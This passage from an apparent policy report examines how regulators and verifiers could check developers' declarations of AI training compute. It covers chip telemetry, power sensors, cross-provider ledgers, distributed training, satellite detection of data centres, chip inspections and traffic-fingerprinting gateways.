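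An owner controls all the software on its machines, including whatever collects the readings. It could report values that no chip ever produced, or values saved from some permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier is useless against this, because the forged readings may describe perfectly ordinary inference. For an owner, then, the 98.2% figure holds only if the hardware protects the readings. Rahman and Tajdari specify three protections:

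- The monitoring program reads the chip's values from a source that the owner cannot alter.
- The chip signs the readings with a key stored in its hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from submitting old readings as new.
- The machine checks at start-up that the monitoring program and the classifier are the approved versions.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that methods based on a chip's own readings depend on tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring firmware that nobody has built yet. A domestic regulator could still require an owner to submit its readings and punish the owner for falsifying them. The regulator would then rely on the owner's fear of punishment and on possible whistleblowers, much as it does with the declaration itself.

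#### The bare-metal tenant

A bare-metal tenant doesn't own the hardware but does control the operating system, where software normally takes the nine readings. Oracle, for example, advertises that it installs no hypervisor or management programs on its bare-metal machines. On such a machine, the tenant can falsify the readings as easily as an owner could.

A provider that keeps control of a server's baseboard management controller could also obtain some chip readings that do not pass through the tenant's software. Servers usually contain this controller, a small separate computer that lets staff supervise the machine from outside its operating system. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how to collect power consumption and performance readings from DGX servers through the controller. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* gives a command for querying a single GPU's power limit the same way, separately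 from the tool that users run on the host.

Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% depends on all nine readings, so the provider would not reach it with power readings alone. Power readings may also be too infrequent to reveal training's rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter detected nearly all undisguised training at two readings a second, but only 33% at one reading a second. Their meter measured a whole site, so the result may not apply exactly to a single server.

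Independent power readings would also help a provider check any readings the tenant chose to share. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on a desktop computer, using a smart plug to measure power at the wall while the GPU reported its own. During ordinary workloads, each additional watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, so a tenant that understated its GPUs' power draw would risk contradicting the provider's meter. Agreement on power would not prove that the other eight readings had not been falsified. But the smart plug was also useful against several of the disguises, because they put a heavy load on parts of the computer that the GPU's readings did not cover.

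| | Tenant on a host run by the provider | Bare-metal tenant | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the software that takes the nine readings | Provider | Tenant | Owner |
| What an outsider can measure without that software | Power and network traffic | Power and network traffic, perhaps including readings from the management controller | Only what a verifier's own sensors record |
| What makes the nine readings credible | The provider's control of the host | Protected hardware, or in part a comparison with the provider's measurements | Protected hardware, or in part a comparison with the verifier's sensors |

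When it comes to the chips' own readings, a bare-metal tenant is much closer to an owner than to an ordinary tenant. This seriously weakens the argument that leasing makes training easier to verify, because the largest developers may lease this way, as OpenAI does from CoreWeave. The provider's remaining advantage is that it owns the servers, so its staff can attach instruments to them without the tenant's help, although a contract like OpenAI's may limit what it can do with the measurements.

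### Sensors that the verifier owns

A verifier that can attach its own sensor to the power supply does not have to trust any software on the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings. Of these, 930 captured undisguised work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and 680 captured disguised training.

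A classifier built from the undisguised recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work was about 97% accurate on language models that were not used to build it. The verifier may not need such fast equipment, because accuracy remained between 92% and 95% at the three lowest sampling rates tested, the slowest of which was about 38,000 measurements a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each time building the classifier without examples of the disguise being tested. The classifier detected at least 99% of training under three disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. When they added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during a parameter update, detection of the fourth rose to at least 98%. On the four models for which they report a slowdown, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the slowdown were similar on a large cluster, a developer hiding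 a 53-day run this way would need roughly 73 to 170 days on the same chips.

The main uncertainty is whether results from a single chip apply elsewhere. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a verifier's five-second sample of a real run might not. The inference recordings showed the chip only processing prompts, so the classifier had no examples of answer generation, which is a large part of what a commercial inference cluster does.

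#### Checking against the declared work

In Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier instead records the chip's current during the operator's declared work, then flags any current that looks different. This approach needs no examples of disguised training. To evade it, disguised training has to closely resemble the declared work, which is harder than just looking unlike training.

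Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work consisted of generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. On the main test day, he hid training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes among stretches of declared inference. His monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes he scored, typically within three seconds. The detections include 47 episodes that began when the alarm was already on.

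The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 5,700 an hour across the example cluster. A verifier could disregard alarms on isolated chips, since a large training run should set off thousands of alarms at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

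An alarm from this method shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The verifier would have to investigate each alarm to find out whether the cause was training, a new product or a mistake in the declaration.

The method also depends on an honest and complete reference recording. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training, and it then misses hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An honest verifier can cause a similar failure by accident. In one test, Kimpson included idle time in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold but not in those that defined normal work, and the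 monitor missed all 188 episodes.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the reference recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. His declared work came from a single model with 168 million parameters, about 1/3,000 the size of the one in the example. A commercial developer that serves many models and changes them often would need a much larger reference, and Kimpson did not measure how the effort would grow.

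He also tested classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. The version built with disguised examples labelled all of his declared prompt reading as training. The version built without them labelled only 2.4% of it as training, but completely missed one of three hidden runs. His equipment was slower than theirs, and he could not fully reproduce their accuracy on their own recordings, so some of the difference may come from the measurements. Still, a verifier should not assume that a classifier built in one laboratory will work in another data centre.

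#### One meter for a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking at a site with 50,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues propose instead using a single meter on the site's power supply to look for the rhythm that training produces in power draw, about one cycle a second. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under the strongest disguise they tried, 13% of runs still escaped detection after a day. In a small experiment, that disguise made the developer use 93% more compute to achieve the same result.

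The method has not been tested at a real data centre. Its false-alarm rate is especially uncertain because the researchers' own model of inference has not been checked against measured power data. Bulk inference could set off the detector, as could other machinery with a regular cycle. Batteries or other equipment that smooths a site's power draw could hide the rhythm of training, and an operator may install such equipment just to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

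### From training time to training compute

Verifying a declaration of training compute requires knowing how long the training lasted and how many chips took part. Even a perfect classifier would only detect that the cluster was used for training, which the developer in the example already openly says.

At 40% utilisation, the undeclared operations would take the full cluster about six days, so the run would last 59 days instead of 53. A reliable timeline could expose this if the verifier also knew the utilisation. Otherwise, the developer could claim that the chips had worked more slowly, which would make 59 days consistent with the declared compute.

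The developer might also explain the extra days as experiments. Most experiments are training runs, so a classifier that separates training from inference would correctly label them as training and leave the dispute unresolved. The size of the jobs would be better evidence, and a record of network traffic could show it. Hundreds of small experiments would appear as many separate groups of chips, while the main run would link nearly all the chips. The record could not show whether two large runs trained the same model.

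Much of reinforcement learning looks like inference but probably counts as training under the European Commission's rules. A verifier that subtracted all apparent inference from the total would therefore underestimate training compute. None of the three experimental studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, although developers increasingly use it.

A verifier also cannot easily skip classification and calculate the number of operations from power, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In a paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computation an operator could hide without its energy use contradicting its declaration. On NVIDIA's older A100, they found a way to hide at least 41% of the chip's full capacity. They could not rule out hiding more than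 100%, because undeclared work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

Under the most favourable conditions considered, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to the example cluster, it would be about 2.5×10^25 operations over 100 days, more than twice what the developer left out.

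## Adding up compute across several clusters

Invoices, power readings and network records each describe one cluster, but large developers usually use more than one. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Meta owns most of its chips and rents others. Each provider knows how much compute it supplied but not how much the developer used elsewhere, so none can confirm that a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

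Leasing can make total compute harder to verify. If the developer in the running example kept all 50,000 chips at one site it owned, it would hold the records of the whole run. If it rented them from three providers, the records would be more trustworthy, but a verifier would have to find all three before calculating the total.

A single run can also span several sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, at distances the companies have not published. They expect multi-site training to become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first.

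### Summing one customer's jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for providers and a central body to reconstruct a developer's total compute. The method targets "compute structuring", in which a developer splits or disguises its work to avoid regulation. The same calculation would also work when a developer uses several providers for ordinary commercial reasons.

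The first step is to sort each customer's jobs. For every job, the provider records the total operations, the operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds set thresholds on all three measures or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two thresholds counts as "potentially training". Only a job below all three thresholds is excluded. Seferis and Fist prefer to flag too many jobs rather than too few, because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection. They also argue that a customer can disguise a job by adding fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs.

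The second step adds up the compute used by the customer's remaining jobs. It counts jobs that run one after another together, even if nothing else connects them, because a developer can pause a run, move the partly trained model and continue elsewhere. It counts simultaneous jobs together only if they exchange more than a set amount of data, since clusters that train one model together have to share their results. It also combines the two kinds of sum. If a total passes the legal threshold, the case goes to an inspector.

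Seferis and Fist work with a legal threshold of 10^26 operations but suggest setting the first step's filter at about 10^24. A filter at 10^26 would discard every part of a divided run before the second step could add the parts together. With the filter at 10^24, a run of 10^26 would have to be split into more than 100 parts for all of them to fall below it. A part of 10^24 operations takes about 290 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same margin would put the filter at 10^23.

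Suppose a developer rents from three providers and all the chips run at 40% utilisation:

| Provider | H100s | Days | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20,000 | 1–50 | 3.4×10^25 |
| B | 20,000 | 51–100 | 3.4×10^25 |
| C | 20,000 | 1–100 | 6.8×10^25 |

Each job is well above 10^24 and below 10^26. The jobs at A and B run one after the other, so the central body adds them and gets 6.8×10^25, which is still below the threshold. The job at C overlaps with both. If C's cluster exchanged enough data with the other two, the total is about 1.4×10^26 and an inspector takes over. If C's chips were being used to answer users' questions, there would be no such exchange, and the largest sum would stay at 6.8×10^25.

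The rule for consecutive jobs will cause some false alarms. A developer that trains one model with 6×10^25 operations in spring and an unrelated one with 5×10^25 in autumn has a combined total above 10^26, though neither model reaches that alone. The inspector would have to find out whether the second run started from the first model's parameters, and only the developer's records are likely to show that.

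The published method also sends a case to an inspector if the work is fast enough, whatever its total compute, and this test would refer many more cases. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three to four years. For 10^26 operations in three years, the limit is about 1.06×10^18 operations per second, which 2,700 H100s reach at 40% utilisation. Each of the three leases in the table exceeds this limit on its own.

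At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is enough for nearly 6,000 clusters of 2,700 H100-equivalents each. No existing regulator could inspect more than a fraction of them, so a regulator that only has to enforce a threshold on total operations would do better to drop the speed test and rely on compute added up across clusters.

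### Testing the assumptions

Seferis and Fist argue for their method in theory but did not test it on a provider's records. They note that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training, and they give no figures for the thresholds on link speed and data exchange. The number of innocent customers the method would flag is therefore unknown.

The method does not need a very accurate classifier or readings from inside the machines, because the provider can calculate most of the inputs from the hardware it allocated and the traffic through its switches. Much of the method would still work under a bare-metal lease if the contract allowed the provider to analyse the traffic.

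Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed nine notable "hyperscalers", the largest operators of data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The list did not include CoreWeave, which now supplies OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the count to eleven. Some of these companies, such as Meta, mainly use their chips themselves, so the number that rent out capacity on this scale may still be below ten. Seferis and Fist say the exact number is unimportant, and a central body could indeed handle eleven reports as easily as nine.

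More seriously, the assumption covers only companies that can host a whole frontier run, while a divided run needs only companies that can host a part. Many more firms can supply 290 H100s than 50,000. Epoch AI estimates that even the largest data centres each hold less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, so plenty of capacity lies outside them. To find every part above the 10^24 filter, the central body would need reports from small providers too.

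The method also requires each customer to have the same identity at every provider, because the second step starts from a list of one customer's jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. Somebody would have to issue these identifiers and make sure that a parent company and its affiliates share one. In the example, suppose the customer at C is an affiliate that C has not traced to the developer. The central body would then count two customers with 6.8×10^25 operations each, and neither case would go to an inspector. Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to address this risk.

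Seferis and Fist see reporting to a central body as mainly a political problem, since providers already collect the data but governments would have to agree on a common procedure. Governments have made little progress towards one. Seferis and Fist took their 10^26 threshold from an executive order that ended in January 2025, and the American export rule adds up linked data centres only to identify capacity available to restricted foreign companies.

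They also assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. They would consider it "effectively safe" if detection forced a developer to take three years or more, because the rest of the field would have moved on. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 3.7×10^24 three years later. Because their method's thresholds may have to change, they want it reviewed regularly.

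California's definition of a frontier model has no time limit, so a run that slowly passed 10^26 operations over three years would still produce one. Counting a long delay as success therefore does not match the law, though it is a sensible way to think about danger. A central body checking declarations would have to keep its records for as long as a run might last, and could not discard slow jobs as harmless.

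### Training over distant sites

The test for simultaneous jobs relies on heavy traffic between clusters. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each cluster has a copy of the model and its own share of the training text, and the clusters exchange their adjustments after every update. Each time, a cluster sends about as much data as the model contains. For the example's 500 billion parameters, at four bytes each, that is 2 terabytes. If every update covers 63 million tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for DeepSeek-V3, training on 30 trillion tokens takes about 476,000 updates. Each cluster then sends roughly 950,000 terabytes in total, too much for any provider to overlook.

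Newer methods need far less traffic between clusters. With DiLoCo, published in 2023, each cluster trains alone for up to 500 updates and then shares the accumulated change, which cuts the traffic about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist doubted that this would work for frontier models, partly because the experiments they knew of used four small servers and models of at most a billion parameters.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) divided training among eight groups of chips that did not have to wait for one another. Their models, with up to 9 billion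 parameters, scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. It can also combine different generations of chips in one run, so a verifier would need to know the chip type at each site to estimate the total compute.

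Splitting a run across clusters may make training less efficient, which would help the verifier. Epoch AI concludes from earlier experiments that going from one cluster to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A developer would then need 50% more operations to get an equally good model, which would take the run further over any threshold. Google's newer results show no clear loss with eight groups, but its models were far smaller than the one in the example.

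#### How low the data threshold would have to be

Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for data exchange a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of conventional training. Participants in Covenant-72B cut traffic about 4,400-fold by sharing their changes after every 30 updates and sending only one value in 64, using 14 bits for each instead of 32. If the same savings were possible in the example, each cluster would send about 220 terabytes in 100 days.

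A threshold of 950 terabytes, three orders of magnitude below conventional traffic, would miss this. A threshold of 95 terabytes would catch it, but would also flag a developer that only copied its training text from one provider to another, since 30 trillion tokens at about four bytes each take up 120 terabytes. The provider could distinguish the two by recording the direction and duration of traffic, because a copy travels once and in one direction, while clusters that train together send data both ways for weeks or months. Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to occur at regular intervals, though Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask such patterns.

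The central body would also have to look for traffic that clusters exchange through a shared third point. In Google's system, the groups of chips send their updates to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. Participants in Covenant-72B uploaded their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and downloaded the others' from there. A test for direct traffic between two AI clusters would find little or nothing in either case. The central body might therefore need records from storage companies that don't rent out AI chips.

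Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if clusters can train almost independently. They say a developer might do this by training the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them at the end. Researchers have tried this only far below frontier scale. If it worked at frontier scale, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need signed evidence from the chips themselves.

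#### Runs with no single customer

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 operations by the standard formula, roughly 190 times fewer than the run in the example and below even the 10^24 filter. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest internet-wide runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The compute used in internet-wide runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubts that the organisers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

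However, legal thresholds do not rise as frontier training runs grow. If internet-wide runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, one would pass 10^26 operations in under two years. Even a network with the peak capacity of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could perform about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, above the EU's threshold. Adding up compute by customer would not help with such a run, because Covenant-72B's participants joined freely, some with as few as eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

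Ansari warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. This is a distant prospect for companies that file declarations today. Epoch AI expects them to keep using large data centres, which are more efficient, and those data centres are hard to hide. Their runs may still spread over more sites, so the verifier's more immediate problem is collecting records from all of them.

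### Who could hold the ledger

To add up the records, somebody has to keep a combined ledger. Each entry would need to list the cluster's user, the number and type of chips, the dates, the estimated operations and any large data exchanges with other clusters.

A regulator could compel every provider in its jurisdiction to report and punish false entries. But one training run can use sites in several states or countries, and a regulator in California may struggle to get records from a provider in Norway. BIS has wider experience with chip records, but Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but they think this would not fully close the gap even if Congress approved it.

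An industry body could start sooner, and Seferis and Fist think some providers might share data voluntarily. But if the ledger is voluntary, a developer with something to hide could rent from a provider that does not take part.

An auditor hired by the developer has a similar problem. It could collect invoices, under strict confidentiality, from every provider the developer names, but it could not discover one that the developer left out. Providers therefore have to report whether or not anyone has asked about a particular customer. Once an accreditation system exists, a workable compromise might be to legally require providers to report to an accredited auditor, which would tell the regulator only about customers whose totals pass a threshold.

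The holder of the ledger would also have to avoid counting chips twice. If one provider leases 10,000 chips from another and rents them to a developer, both providers may report them. Serial numbers would solve this by showing that the two entries refer to the same chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, mainly so that BIS can demand the return of randomly chosen chips to check that nobody has smuggled them abroad. The registry could also be used to detect double counting.

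A chip registry based on sales records could also help with clusters that developers own. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, a developer that uses its own chips counts as a provider, so it would have to report its own use to the ledger. The registry would give the ledger's holder an independent count of the developer's chips, which the holder could use to calculate the maximum number of operations the developer could have performed in a given period. Avellar and Grunewald designed their registry for exports, so it would have to cover domestic sales as well to help with clusters in the United States. They also doubt that foreign governments and resellers would all cooperate in reporting later sales.

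Even if every chip were counted, the developer would still report its own use of them. Suppose it rents half of the 50,000 chips in the example and owns the other half. At 40% utilisation, the rented chips perform about 8.5×10^25 operations in 100 days, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. Seventeen days of training on the owned chips at the same rate would bring the total to the threshold, and the developer's own entry would be the ledger's only record of those days.

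## Physical evidence about a cluster its developer owns

No outside company counts the chip-hours of a cluster that its developer owns. A verifier can partly make up for this with physical evidence, because 50,000 chips need a large building and a lot of electricity and cooling. The verifier can estimate from outside how many chips a site could hold, and can count them if it has access. To check what the chips computed, it has to install its own equipment or rely on records that the chips produce.

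### Estimates without access

Epoch AI keeps a database of the largest AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers built it. They found candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. In the images, they looked mainly at cooling equipment, which distinguishes data centres from other buildings.

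The database covers sites with about 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Epoch AI looked only for large, conspicuous facilities, so a site's absence from the database is only weak evidence that it does not exist. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

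Ownership figures can help a verifier decide what to ask, even though they don't show where the chips are. If a developer owned 100,000 chips and declared one site with 50,000, the verifier would ask what happened to the others.

#### From chips to megawatts and back

To estimate the number of chips from a site's electricity supply, a verifier must know how much power each chip needs. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure from an NVIDIA datasheet of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt each. The 50,000 chips in the running example would therefore draw about 50 megawatts.

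A verifier who learned from a power contract that the site could draw 50 megawatts would reverse the calculation:

50 megawatts ÷ 1 kilowatt = 50,000 chips

The upper limit is then 4.3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the same as with a provider's invoice for 50,000 H100s, but here the number of chips is an estimate. The table shows how the result changes if the true power per chip is somewhat lower or higher.

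| Assumed power per chip | Chips on 50 megawatts | Most they could do in 100 days | At 40% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 kilowatts | 62,500 | 5.3×10^26 | 2.1×10^26 |
| 1 kilowatt | 50,000 | 4.3×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 |
| 1.3 kilowatts | 38,500 | 3.3×10^26 | 1.3×10^26 |

To get a safe upper limit, the verifier should assume the lowest plausible power per chip. It also needs to know the chip type, because newer chips usually do more arithmetic per watt. The limit on operations is for 16-bit arithmetic, so it doubles if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers.

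The contract also doesn't show how much of the supply the developer uses, and a new site may stand half empty for months. Electricity bills are better evidence. At full load, the example cluster would use about 120 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. But if the cluster ran at 40% utilisation, the undeclared tenth of the run would take about six days and use only 7 gigawatt-hours, which the developer could attribute to experiments or to serving users.

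Outside estimates therefore do not help detect the small lie in the example. They can show that a site is far too small for a declared run, or that a supposedly modest site has room for a much larger run.

#### Finding sites nobody has declared

A verifier also wants to know whether the developer has a second cluster elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. At that size, the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them looks odd.

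The operator of a 1-megawatt cluster can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

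Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. A utility can give a verifier a list of sites to investigate, but it can't tell which of them train AI models.

At 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s to reach the legal threshold of 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is a 29-megawatt site, which satellites should find. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the same time takes only about 2,900 chips and 3 megawatts, which Clymer's classifier would probably miss. A developer willing to train for a year could also reach 10^26 with about 8,000 chips and 8 megawatts.

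Deliberate concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s is difficult to rule out, though an owner would struggle to conceal one at the upper end. The verifier in the running example is worried about a second cluster of 50,000 chips, which is in the middle of that range. Sales records give only a loose limit on how many chips could be hidden, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that nobody can trace around a million chips. A register of large clusters would help only if owners who wanted to hide a site had reason to fear leaving it out.

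### Counting and locating the chips

Once a verifier knows where a cluster is and can get in, it can count the chips directly. Avellar and Grunewald assess six ways of checking that exported chips are where they should be:

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
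| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote inspection with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough that an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location check by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

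The effectiveness ratings concern smuggling. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would struggle to hide that its chips had gone elsewhere.

In an on-site inspection, the owner first submits an inventory with serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then visit, compare a random sample of chips with the inventory and photograph what they find. People have allegedly deceived inspectors of exported chips before. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the machines work and to check the labels for signs of tampering. They also suggest using a cryptographic signature to confirm the identity of a switched-on chip, because serial numbers can be forged too.

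A developer that understates its capacity has more chips on site than its inventory lists, whereas an export inspector is looking for chips that have gone missing. An inspector of training compute should therefore choose machines on the floor at random and look them up in the inventory, as well as picking serial numbers from the inventory and asking to see the machines. If a tenth of the installed chips were missing from the inventory, a random sample of 29 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. This works only if the inspector can enter every room.

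Video checks are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

A return request avoids the visit. The regulator picks a serial number, and the owner has a day or two to send that chip to a nearby office. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden is small because data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056. But returning a chip mainly shows that it was still in the country, which is rarely in doubt for an American developer's cluster in Tennessee.

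#### Location by signal delay

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 2 milliseconds after the challenge is sent comes from at most 300 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

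Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

The cost is small compared with the price of the chips, although estimates differ. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, citing the same underlying study, puts it at less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance.

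An owner could delay replies to make a chip's position less certain, or use unusually fast private links to make it appear to be elsewhere. The location check also fails for a chip that is switched off or disconnected. A verifier could use the check to confirm that 50,000 declared chips are at the declared site, but not to rule out other chips there.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, concentrated on counting material at Iraq's declared facilities and failed to detect the country's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After that failure, the agency began to consider all the information it had about a country. An inspector of AI chips would likewise need to compare the chips on site with sales records, power use and tips from staff.

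### Recording everything that enters and leaves

To learn what the chips did, a verifier needs equipment on the site. Current sensors on power cables are one option. Another is to record the cluster's communications with the outside world, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their method works like this:

1. The owner routes every connection between the cluster and the outside through a gateway device. The verifier makes sure that no other connection exists.
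2. The gateway removes places where the owner could hide a message. It overwrites spare fields in each packet of data with random numbers and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information.
3. The gateway calculates a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Both sides record when each hash arrives.
4. The owner stores the original data, together with a record of the work that produced it.
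5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work. If the repeated work produces the same output and the same hash, the declaration was accurate for that piece of traffic.

The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

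Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. Each random number in the second step combines one number from each party, and each party commits to its own before seeing the other's. Optical splitters on the fibre give both sides a copy of the signal, so the owner can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes.

Hashes also protect the owner's secrets because nobody can reverse a hash, although a verifier could guess the content of a very short message. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this by hashing larger groups, for example 100 packets at a time.

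They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The main running cost is storage. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving users at full speed, they estimate that a year's records would fill at most €22.5 million worth of hard drives, a limit they call pessimistic. At the same rate, storing 100 days of records for the 50,000 chips in the running example would cost about €3 million.

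#### What the traffic leaves out

Nobody has built the gateway yet, although several of its parts are in use in financial and military networks. The design also relies on the secure facility to repeat the work exactly and on guards or cameras to detect hidden cables and radio links, and both jobs are difficult.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Language models choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences between chips make their output hard to reproduce exactly. An owner could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If the example cluster served users at the 2,000 tokens per second per chip that Cankaya and colleagues assume, the owner could smuggle out 10 million bits a second. At that rate, smuggling out a secret model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each would take about nine days. Software that makes a model's output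 exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek published some in 2026.

A more basic problem with using this method to check a declaration of training compute is that it mainly stops an owner from getting the results of secret work out of the building. The developer in the example openly exports a finished model, and the file is the same size whether training took 9×10^25 operations or 1.005×10^26.

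The incoming traffic would be more revealing. At four bytes per token, 33.5 trillion tokens take up 134 terabytes, compared with 120 terabytes for the declared 30 trillion. But the developer could bring in only 120 terabytes and train on some of it twice, or generate the extra tokens inside the cluster.

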